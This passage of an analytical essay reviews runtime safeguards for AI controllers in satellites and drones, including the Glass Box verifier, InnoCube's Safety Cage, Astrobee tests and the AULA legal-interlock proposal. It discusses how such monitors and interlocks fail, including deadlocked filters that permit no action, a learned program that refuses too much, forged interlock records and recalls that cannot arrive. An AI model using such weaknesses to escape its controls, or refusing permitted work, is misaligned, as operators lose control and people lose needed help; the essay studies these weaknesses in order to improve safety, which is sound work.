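| Collision risk | Below 1 in 10,000 | About 2 in a million | Block |
| Battery floor | At least 20% charge | 31% | Block |
| Radiation | Memory errors below a set rate | 8.3 per million bits a day | Flag |
| Model confidence | Uncertainty of 0.55 or less | 0.29 | Flag |

The verifier, the part that decides, also gives each broken rule a severity:

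- **Approve** the command if it satisfies all six rules.
- **Block** it if a broken rule's severity reaches a set threshold.
- **Flag** it if it breaks a rule but the severity stays below the threshold.

In the example, the satellite postpones a flagged command.

These six rules apply to one command at a time. Seven more rules, written in temporal logic, cover sequences of events. One requires the satellite to report any anomaly to the ground within two orbits. Another keeps it in safe mode until its recovery is confirmed.

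Both rules depend on events the satellite may not control. Two orbits take about 192 minutes, and a satellite with a single ground station can easily go longer than that between passes. In standard temporal logic, "safe mode until recovery is confirmed" also requires that the confirmation eventually come. If it has to come from Earth and the radio has failed, the satellite cannot meet that requirement.

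### A wildfire and a missing half watt

The preprint's example begins 47 minutes into a 96-minute orbit, three minutes before the satellite enters the Earth's shadow. The AI asks to run a model that looks for wildfires in the satellite's pictures. The solar panels are generating 4.20 watts, the satellite's ordinary equipment uses 3.70, and the model would add 0.52:

4.20 − (3.70 + 0.52) = −0.02 W

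The request breaks the rule, which requires a margin of at least 0.5 watts. The violation's severity is 0.62, below the blocking threshold, and the request satisfies the other five rules, so Glass Box flags it.

The verifier also calculates an "explainability score" by adding up the weights of the rules that the command satisfies. The power rule has a weight of 0.30 here because an eclipse is near, and the other five rules have a weight of 0.14 each. The command satisfies only those five, so its score is 5 × 0.14 = 0.70.

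This score isn't very informative. An approved command has satisfied every rule, so it always scores 1. With the same weights, a command that broke only the collision rule would score 0.86, higher than the wildfire request, even though a serious collision risk is worse. The log of which rules failed, and by how much, would be far more useful to an engineer.

### Six minutes later, in the dark

Glass Box postpones the wildfire request by six minutes, to minute 53. The preprint calls this the "post-eclipse solar window", but the eclipse only starts at minute 50.

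A satellite on a 96-minute orbit can spend up to about 35 minutes in Earth's shadow. In *Learning in Orbit*, Lupu, Grauer and colleagues (2026) report that their CubeSat, on a 94-minute orbit, is in shadow for about 30% of the time, or 28 minutes. A six-minute wait would be long enough only if the eclipse lasted less than three minutes, which happens when an orbit only just crosses the edge of the shadow. On an ordinary orbit, the wait should be more than half an hour.

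If Glass Box checks the request again at minute 53, it will refuse because the margin will be −4.22 watts. If it doesn't check again, the model will run in the dark on battery power, which the rule was supposed to prevent.

Waiting for sunlight may not be enough either. According to the preprint, the panels will recover to more than 4.5 watts and the request will pass comfortably. But at 4.5 watts the margin would be 0.28, which is still too small, and the panels need to generate at least 4.72 watts.

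The timing error is easy to correct, but the power rule itself has a deeper fault. Suppose a command changes the satellite's power use by *x* watts. In shadow the panels generate nothing, so the rule requires

0 − (3.70 + *x*) ≥ 0.5,

which means that *x* must be −4.20 or less. The satellite would have to cut its power use by more than it is using. Even if it switched itself off completely, its margin would be zero, half a watt short of the requirement.

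The safe default of doing nothing therefore also breaks the rule. The ordinary equipment will presumably keep running, since Glass Box checks only new commands from the AI. Those commands could include switching off an instrument to save the battery. If that saved one watt, the margin would improve from −3.70 to −2.70, but Glass Box would still reject the command.

The deadlock condition in the admission test for new rules would expose this problem before launch. A solver searching for a situation with no permitted action could find "solar power = 0" almost immediately, provided its inputs included the fact that the satellite passes through shadow. Barma and colleagues used a solver and a model checker to verify the seven temporal rules, but none of those rules requires the satellite to have a permitted action at all times. For example, a filter that refused every action would satisfy the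 rule against running AI models on a low battery.

### Counting the battery

A satellite gets through each eclipse on energy it has stored, so a better rule would compare amounts of energy. It could predict the battery's charge at the end of the next eclipse:

charge at the end = charge now + solar energy − energy for ordinary equipment − energy for the request

Glass Box would approve the request if the result stayed above the 20% floor, preferably with something in reserve.

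The preprint's example gives the battery's charge as a percentage, so the size of the battery here is invented. Suppose it holds 30 watt-hours, the eclipse lasts 35 minutes and the wildfire model runs for two:

| | Watt-hours |
|---|---:|
| Charge now (31%) | 9.30 |
| Gain in the last three minutes of sunlight | +0.03 |
| Ordinary equipment during the eclipse | −2.16 |
| Wildfire model | −0.02 |
| Charge at the end (about 24%) | 7.15 |

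The request passes, so the satellite could look for the fire straight away. The ordinary equipment uses more than 100 times as much energy as the model, so refusing to run the model would save little battery power.

With a battery of only 15 watt-hours, the charge would fall to about 17% even if the model never ran. The satellite would therefore need to switch off some of its ordinary equipment before the eclipse, but nothing in the original rule would make it do so.

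A forecast that stops at the end of one eclipse is still too short. If the panels generate 4.20 watts throughout the 61 minutes of sunlight, the satellite gains about 0.5 watt-hours and then loses 2.16 in the dark. The 30-watt-hour battery would drop below its floor during the second eclipse even if the AI drew no power. To break even, the panels would have to average about 5.8 watts in sunlight. They may, since 4.20 could be a low reading taken near the edge of the shadow, but the example doesn't establish this.

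The repaired rule therefore needs two more parts. First, it should allow optional work only if the battery can recover over a full orbit, for the same reason that a runtime-assurance monitor's prediction must end in a state the machine can maintain. Second, it should always allow equipment the satellite needs to survive and any command that saves power, so that at least one action is permitted while the satellite is in darkness.

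### What the timing proof leaves out

Barma and colleagues prove that the time needed to check a command grows in proportion to the number of rules, whatever the size of the AI model. Twelve rules take about twice as long as six. The argument is simple because each rule compares a few numbers. This scaling is an advantage on a slow onboard processor.

But the proof covers only the steps after the numbers are available. The design measures the model's confidence by running it 20 times with random parts of the network switched off and checking how much the answers vary. Comparing the result with 0.55 is quick, but the 20 runs take longer with a bigger model.

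The designers expect the confidence rule to catch a radiation-damaged model, because its answers should become less certain. The rule won't catch a model that is confidently wrong, a weakness it shares with the ethical governor's certainty threshold. If the model only chooses between "fire" and "no fire", an uncertainty of 0.55 corresponds to about 76% confidence, and the example's 0.29 to about 92%.

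For a data centre in orbit, the preprint proposes one copy of Glass Box for each stream of decisions. These copies would share one battery. Suppose the panels generate 5 watts and the ordinary equipment uses 3.70. One request for 0.52 watts leaves 0.78 to spare, which is enough, but two leave 0.26, which is not. If two copies check at the same moment, each may count only its own request and approve it. Something has to reserve the power for the first request before the second copy makes its calculation.

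The preprint contains only simulation and analysis, as it acknowledges. It promises measurements on real chips in later papers, but no such measurements appear to have been published so far. One planned set of timings uses QEMU, which imitates a processor in software, so it would not show how fast the checks run on the chip itself.

A "closed-loop" test would probably have caught the six-minute error. In this kind of test, each decision changes the simulated spacecraft, which then produces the next readings. Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026) say in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* that traditional spacecraft tests often replay recorded data instead. A replay test can confirm that the verifier flags the wildfire request at minute 47, but a closed-loop test would continue to minute 53, when the simulated panels would be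 generating no power.

The six rules are also fixed for one mission. Barma and colleagues leave it to future work to generate rules automatically for other missions, and they give no procedure for amending the existing ones, even though their power rule needs an amendment. If a satellite flew with that rule, somebody would have to decide who could correct it and how the satellite would recognise a genuine correction. Glass Box enforces its rules separately from the AI, as a constitution should. But it governs individual commands and not how other rules are made, so for now it is closer to a well-documented filter than to a constitution.

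*Satellite Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI on satellites, recommends a different division of work, in which a language model proposes a series of actions, conventional software checks whether they are physically possible, and flight software or people on the ground give final permission. Engineers decide beforehand which permission each kind of action needs. This would help with the wildfire request, because a mistake in the power calculation would not also determine when the request runs.

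### Limits on AI control in orbit

Nobody appears to have flown Glass Box, but learned controllers have operated in space since 2025 under simpler limits. Most of these tests let the AI turn a spacecraft without changing its orbit. Hobbs and colleagues explain that a bad turn can point the solar panels or antenna the wrong way but is easier to manage than a bad thruster firing.

Designers have good reason to add a filter even when they have trained the controller to be careful. In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Reorientation with Pointing Keep-Out Constraint*, Yang and Ben-Larbi (2026) trained a simulated satellite to turn without pointing at a forbidden part of the sky. Penalties during training did not guarantee that it would avoid that area, but a separate safety filter did in the simulation.

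The closest thing in orbit to Glass Box is the "Safety Cage" on InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram German satellite. On 30 October 2025, a neural network trained entirely in simulation turned the satellite to a chosen direction by changing the speed of three spinning wheels. The satellite took 114 seconds to settle within one degree of the target. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the first successful test of an AI attitude controller on a satellite in orbit.

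The Safety Cage limits how fast the wheels may spin and how quickly their speed may change. The software reduces any command that exceeds a limit to that limit. A separate monitor switches the AI off at once if the satellite turns faster than 20 degrees a second about any axis. Each unattended experiment may last at most 15 minutes.

The first network had learned without any limit on its turning rate, so it could trip the monitor on a long turn. The researchers trained it further, penalizing turns faster than 10 degrees a second. This training keeps the controller well away from the limit, and the monitor enforces the limit if the training fails.

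After a breach, InnoCube goes idle and sends no commands to its wheels or magnets. This is a better safe default than Glass Box's because the engineers checked it against the satellite's energy supply. InnoCube has solar panels on all four long sides and generates more power than it uses even while tumbling, so it can stay idle until operators reset it.

Operators can also change the limits by radio. The team tightened them shortly before the first test, then raised the permitted wheel speeds from 1,000 to 1,500 revolutions a minute on two axes and from 500 to 700 on the third. This flexibility was useful, but a mistaken command could also loosen the limits. Bad readings are another hazard. In one test, the measured speed of a wheel jumped by about 185 revolutions a minute although the satellite's motion didn't change. Near the limit, such a jump could cause a false activation.

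Going idle is less suitable for a robot drifting near a wall. On 27 May 2025, a learned controller flew Astrobee, a cube-shaped robot propelled by fans, inside the International Space Station. *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY) International Space Station Astrobee Testing* (Chapin, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) reports eight manoeuvres in about seven minutes. During the first docking attempt, the robot's position error exceeded a set threshold, so the software switched to Astrobee's ordinary controller, which held the robot in place. An operator then ordered a second attempt, and the learned controller docked the robot while the radio signal was lost.

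The switch responded to a real failure, which is good evidence that it works. But the backup may not have been fully independent. The team suspects that the robot had misjudged its own position, and the ordinary controller relies on the same kind of position estimate. A larger position error could have misled both the monitor and the backup.

*Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (2026), a review of the field, recommends checking the age of an observation before acting on it. A command that is within every limit can still be wrong if it arrives too late.

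*ASTREA* (Mousist, 2025) describes a September 2025 experiment outside the Space Station. A small language model controlled one setting, which determined how much a second learned program experimented. The second program managed a computer's processors with the goal of keeping them below 57 °C. The language model was kept out of the fast control loop because it could take more than eight minutes to answer.

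The computer exceeded its temperature limit an average of 82 times in 24 hours when the language model advised on a 15-minute cycle, compared with 66 times without the model. The Station moves between sunlight and shadow every 90 minutes, so some of the advice was out of date when it arrived. When Mousist lengthened the cycle to 90 minutes to match the orbit, the average fell to 22. Results varied widely between runs, so the increase from 66 to 82 could be chance. The drop to 22 is more convincing, but the computer still overheated about once an hour because the language model's narrow permissions restricted what it could change without enforcing the temperature limit.

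## AULA, a proposal to put legal orders on a chip

The Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA) starts from the question of who may set or change a machine's rules. Glass Box has no procedure for deciding this for a satellite. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) presents AULA mainly as a way to establish who is legally responsible when AI programs make payments or move data for companies, but also applies it to military machines. A commander's orders, the rules of engagement and the mission plan each become a legal document with code attached, and a chip inside the machine checks each act against that code.

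### The sentence and the code

The owner first registers the machine. The registry links it to a legal person, such as a defence ministry, and a separate mandate names the officer accountable for it. Digital signatures then tie the legal documents to that registration. Before the enforcement software (the "legal interlock") checks a requested act, it confirms that the system making the request is still the one on the register. This could catch a drone whose software has changed since lawyers reviewed it.

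In AULA, the code beside a legal sentence doesn't have to mean the same as the sentence. This addresses lawyers' long-standing objection that nobody can turn a standard such as "act reasonably" into code. In Blycha and colleagues' example, a contract requires a program to act "as a good agent". The code beside that sentence makes the program call home five times a day to ask how many cinema tickets to buy, and forbids it to buy any if nobody answers. The code determines what the program may do while it runs. If the parties later go to court, the sentence prevails over the code unless they have agreed otherwise.

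This is more honest than claiming to have translated the law into code. But a machine can follow its code exactly and still violate the written sentence an officer approved, and a court can correct that only afterwards.

People drafting these documents describe in plain words what they want enforced. A drafting tool then suggests code from a "curated library", which the drafters or their lawyers review. In African Tech Roundup's *My former teacher wants to put a conscience in AI*, one of Blycha's former students asks whose rules such devices would carry if mostly Western institutions built the legal system behind them. AULA would partly address this by letting each country run its own registry and write its own documents, but whoever curates the library would still influence which rules are easiest to write.

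### One rescue flight

Blycha and colleagues illustrate the military version with Operation ACME VIGIL, a fictional exercise in which a search-and-rescue drone flies through mountains where its radio link is likely to drop. Its mission plan has four "edge" clauses, which run on a chip in the drone, and two "cloud" clauses, which run on a server that holds the drone's legal records. The example gives these clauses labels but no wording, so the rules below are invented:

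| Clause | Runs on | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | Drone | Stay inside the search area |
| E2 | Drone | Stop searching 90 minutes after launch |
| E3 | Drone | Stay above 50 metres if the wind exceeds 12 metres a second |
| E4 | Drone | Get the commander's approval before landing |
| C1 | Server | Compare the route flown with the latest airspace notices |
| C2 | Server | Send every refused manoeuvre to an officer for review |

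An officer approves the plan, and the server sends the edge clauses to the drone in a signed file. At minute 10 the drone's planner proposes a turn into a valley inside the search area, and the chip returns "allow". At minute 15 the link drops. At minute 25 the planner proposes following a faint signal across the boundary, and the chip returns "deny" and blocks the manoeuvre.

At minute 40 the drone finds an injured climber and its planner proposes landing. Clause E4 produces the verdict "escalate", which sends the decision to a person. If the link were working, the commander would receive an exact description of the landing, and approval would permit only that landing. The fourth verdict, "forward", sends a question to the server when a clause depends on information the drone doesn't have, such as whether another aircraft has reserved the landing site.

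Neither "escalate" nor "forward" can produce an answer while the link is down. The drone is then stuck above the climber unless the plan includes a fallback, such as "if no answer comes within two minutes, drop the supplies and stay in the air". Blycha and colleagues say they still have to work out, among other things, how an interlock behaves when it can't reach its server.

When the link returns at minute 70, the drone sends back its records and the server runs the cloud clauses on them. The server may then find, under clause C1, that the drone flew through closed airspace at minute 30. Cloud clauses can only check an out-of-contact drone's actions afterward, so any rule that has to restrain the drone during the flight must be on the chip, along with the data needed to apply it.

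The chip enforces the orders in hardware, so it could keep working if an intruder took over the main computer, as long as it has a clock and a position reading that the main computer can't falsify.

### When a recall cannot arrive

Suppose the commander withdraws the drone's authority at minute 20 because a helicopter needs the airspace. The server records this at once, but the drone has been out of contact since minute 15. AULA deals with this by setting limits before launch on the area, duration and target classes of a mission. The drone's authority lapses at those limits without any message, much as a mine's timer disarms it. (Directive 3000.09 also limits American weapons by time and area.)

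The drone can therefore go on using authority that its commander has withdrawn for

(time the link returns or a limit is reached, whichever is earlier) − (time of withdrawal).

Here the link returns at minute 70, so the helicopter shares the valley with the drone for up to 50 minutes. If the link never came back, they could share it for up to 70 minutes, until the 90-minute limit.

A "call-home clause" can shorten this by requiring the machine to make contact at set intervals. If authority lapses after 30 minutes of silence, the drone loses it at minute 45, 25 minutes after the withdrawal. But the drone would also lose authority at minute 45 if nobody had recalled it and it was in a valley where everyone expected the link to drop. This would be a false activation, and the climber might be harmed as a result. The right interval depends on how often links fail harmlessly and how much damage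 a drone can do when a recall doesn't reach it, and both differ between a rescue and an attack.

Blycha and colleagues describe a revocation as a "hardware stop" once it reaches the machine. That suits a ground robot, but a drone that is forbidden to manoeuvre will fall or hover until its battery is flat. The edge clauses must therefore still permit a safe default, such as flying home by a set route, after the authority to search has ended.

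### Learning that can only restrict

Blycha and colleagues expect to add a program that learns from the commander's past decisions and applies them when nobody has time to ask. They place it under a "monotonic constraint", which lets it narrow the machine's authority but never widen it. If *A* is the set of acts that the clauses allow and *L* is the set that the learned program would allow, the machine may perform only the acts in both:

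permitted acts = *A* ∩ *L*

This set can never be larger than *A*. If the clauses allow landings on slopes of up to 15 degrees and the commander has often refused steep landings, the program may lower the limit to 10 degrees, but it can't raise it to 20. The guarantee is strong because it doesn't depend on how well the program has learned.

It protects against doing too much, but not against doing too little. If *A* and *L* have no act in common, the machine is deadlocked. Blycha and colleagues recognise a commercial version of this problem, in which a program refuses too much and causes its owner to break a contract. They want the legal documents to limit how far the program can narrow its actions, and a rescue plan needs such a limit even more.

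The machine's authority can also grow more slowly. When the commander regularly approves one kind of act, the learned program can propose a permanent change to the clauses. If the commander signs it, the machine no longer has to request approval for that kind of act. The same paper warns that people who review too many requests end up approving them by reflex. In the record, those approvals could look exactly like a settled policy, so someone other than the tired commander should probably review the proposed changes.

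### Two officers' systems must agree

For some acts, AULA can require separate approvals from people such as a commander and a legal officer. Each officer has a separately run interlock that holds part of a digital key and releases it only if that interlock's own verdict is "allow".

In a simplified version, the code that releases a weapon might be 7,312. The system splits it into 2,950 and 4,362 and gives one number to each interlock. The weapon accepts only the sum. If the first number is random and sums wrap around at 10,000, neither number alone reveals anything about the code, so an intruder who takes over one interlock can't fire.

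Blycha and colleagues cite a bronze tally from the ancient Chinese state of Qin as one of their historical precedents. A commander who wanted to mobilise 50 or more armoured soldiers had to match his half of the tally with the ruler's, except in emergencies signalled by beacon fire.

AULA requires two systems to reach the same verdict, which may be a much weaker check than the ethical governor's two-key rule, which requires two people to approve changes to its stored laws. Two systems that receive the same wrong label from the same sensor can make the same mistake, just as a rocket's redundant units can when they read the same faulty mission file. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that shared failures weaken layered safeguards, and they recommend using different models and organisations. For a weapon, the layers also need different sources of information about the target.

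A weapon out of contact can't collect the two parts of the key, so it has to hold fire. An emergency exception like Qin's would weaken this safeguard, because an enemy could jam the link and then try to fake the emergency.

### What "consistency" means in AULA

When machines from two organisations deal with each other under AULA, each interlock signs a record of the document it applied, the version and its verdict. A separate check later compares these records for consistency, whereas a solver would look for conflicts between the rules themselves. If an allied drone used version 2 of a shared agreement while the rescue drone used version 3, the check would find the mismatch and record it against both owners. The flight may be over by then, because only acts that need joint approval have to wait for agreement.

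Even when records match, a machine may not be able to obey all its orders at once. Suppose the rules of engagement forbid flying within 500 metres of a border, and the mission plan requires the drone to reach any distress beacon within ten minutes. If a beacon starts transmitting 300 metres from the border, the drone can't follow both documents, even though both are genuine and current and every interlock could give the same result. A drone working alone also has no second record to compare.

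AULA does check permissions against higher ones. An officer who may search 40 square kilometres can't give a drone authority to search 50, and the drone can't give a smaller drone more authority than it has. This "permission ceiling" limits what lower documents may grant, only an authorised amendment can raise it, and the interlock enforces it separately from the planner. On paper, that gives AULA all three features of a constitution, at least for permissions.

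Duties are harder to handle, because an order to reach the beacon doesn't exceed anybody's permission until the beacon turns out to be near the border. Blycha and colleagues rely heavily on careful drafting and legal review here, and concede that poor drafting "can cause more harm than it prevents". Since the coded clauses are exact, engineers could also run them through a conflict checker before launch, which seems the most useful addition to the proposal.

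### Missing tests and pending patents

Blycha and colleagues call their statements that AULA prevents certain failures "design claims". They still need a formal specification of the four verdicts and a proof that authority never grows as one machine passes it to another. Even that proof would not reveal the conflict at the border. They also need a threat model that includes an interlock that forges or hides its own records and a dishonest server operator. They have not yet reported how much delay the checks add.

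Supercomputer simulations are under way to compare the harm done by AI agents with and without AULA, but the results are not out. The nearest evidence comes from Flinders University in Australia, where researchers put a layer of fixed rules around four language models that answered questions about public services. The layer improved every model over about 12,600 scored responses. This supports keeping rules outside the model, but the researchers recommend their system only for single answers to questions, not for programs that act by themselves.

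The authors also have a commercial interest in the design. Most of them work for Nooriam, a company that has applied for two patents on the architecture, and three, including Blycha, also work for LexChip. The paper's source for the hardware is LexChip's own provisional patent application for "on-device legal enforcement", which records a claim to an idea but is not evidence that a chip works. The paper's disclosure lists a LexChip application for a "compliance system, method and hardware unit", filed in the United States in May 2026 with an Australian counterpart. This is probably the same invention.

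The same three people founded Stirling & Rose, the source of the paper's estimate that infrastructure of this kind could bring Australia A$42 billion within a decade. The paper discloses all these ties. It also urges governments to require registration, which could create a market for these companies' products. None of this makes the design wrong, but independent tests would be much stronger evidence than the authors' own.

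### When a clause depends on recognising a civilian

AULA would reject targeting data that somebody had altered after a sensor recorded it. But a machine can still misidentify a target from unaltered data, as the Patriot battery did when it shot down the British Tornado.

Like the ethical governor, the chip would depend on separate recognition software to apply the clause "do not attack civilians". Schieman argues that better cameras may not be enough, because the meaning of terms in a rule varies and following the law requires reasoning about a situation as a whole.

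Pairing text with code partly solves this problem. A commander could supplement the sentence that protects civilians with code that forbids any attack within two kilometres of a village, or after a set time. The chip can enforce these limits without recognising anybody, provided it has a reliable position and clock. The protection then depends on the commander knowing where civilians will be. It fails if a family flees the village along a road where the code permits attacks.

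Blycha and colleagues leave it to the commander and the legal officer to judge who is a civilian and what harm is proportionate. They defer the detailed application to lethal weapons to a later paper, although their defence tables already cover attacks. That paper will have to address weapons that lose their communications link, because neither officer can then see whether civilians are present.
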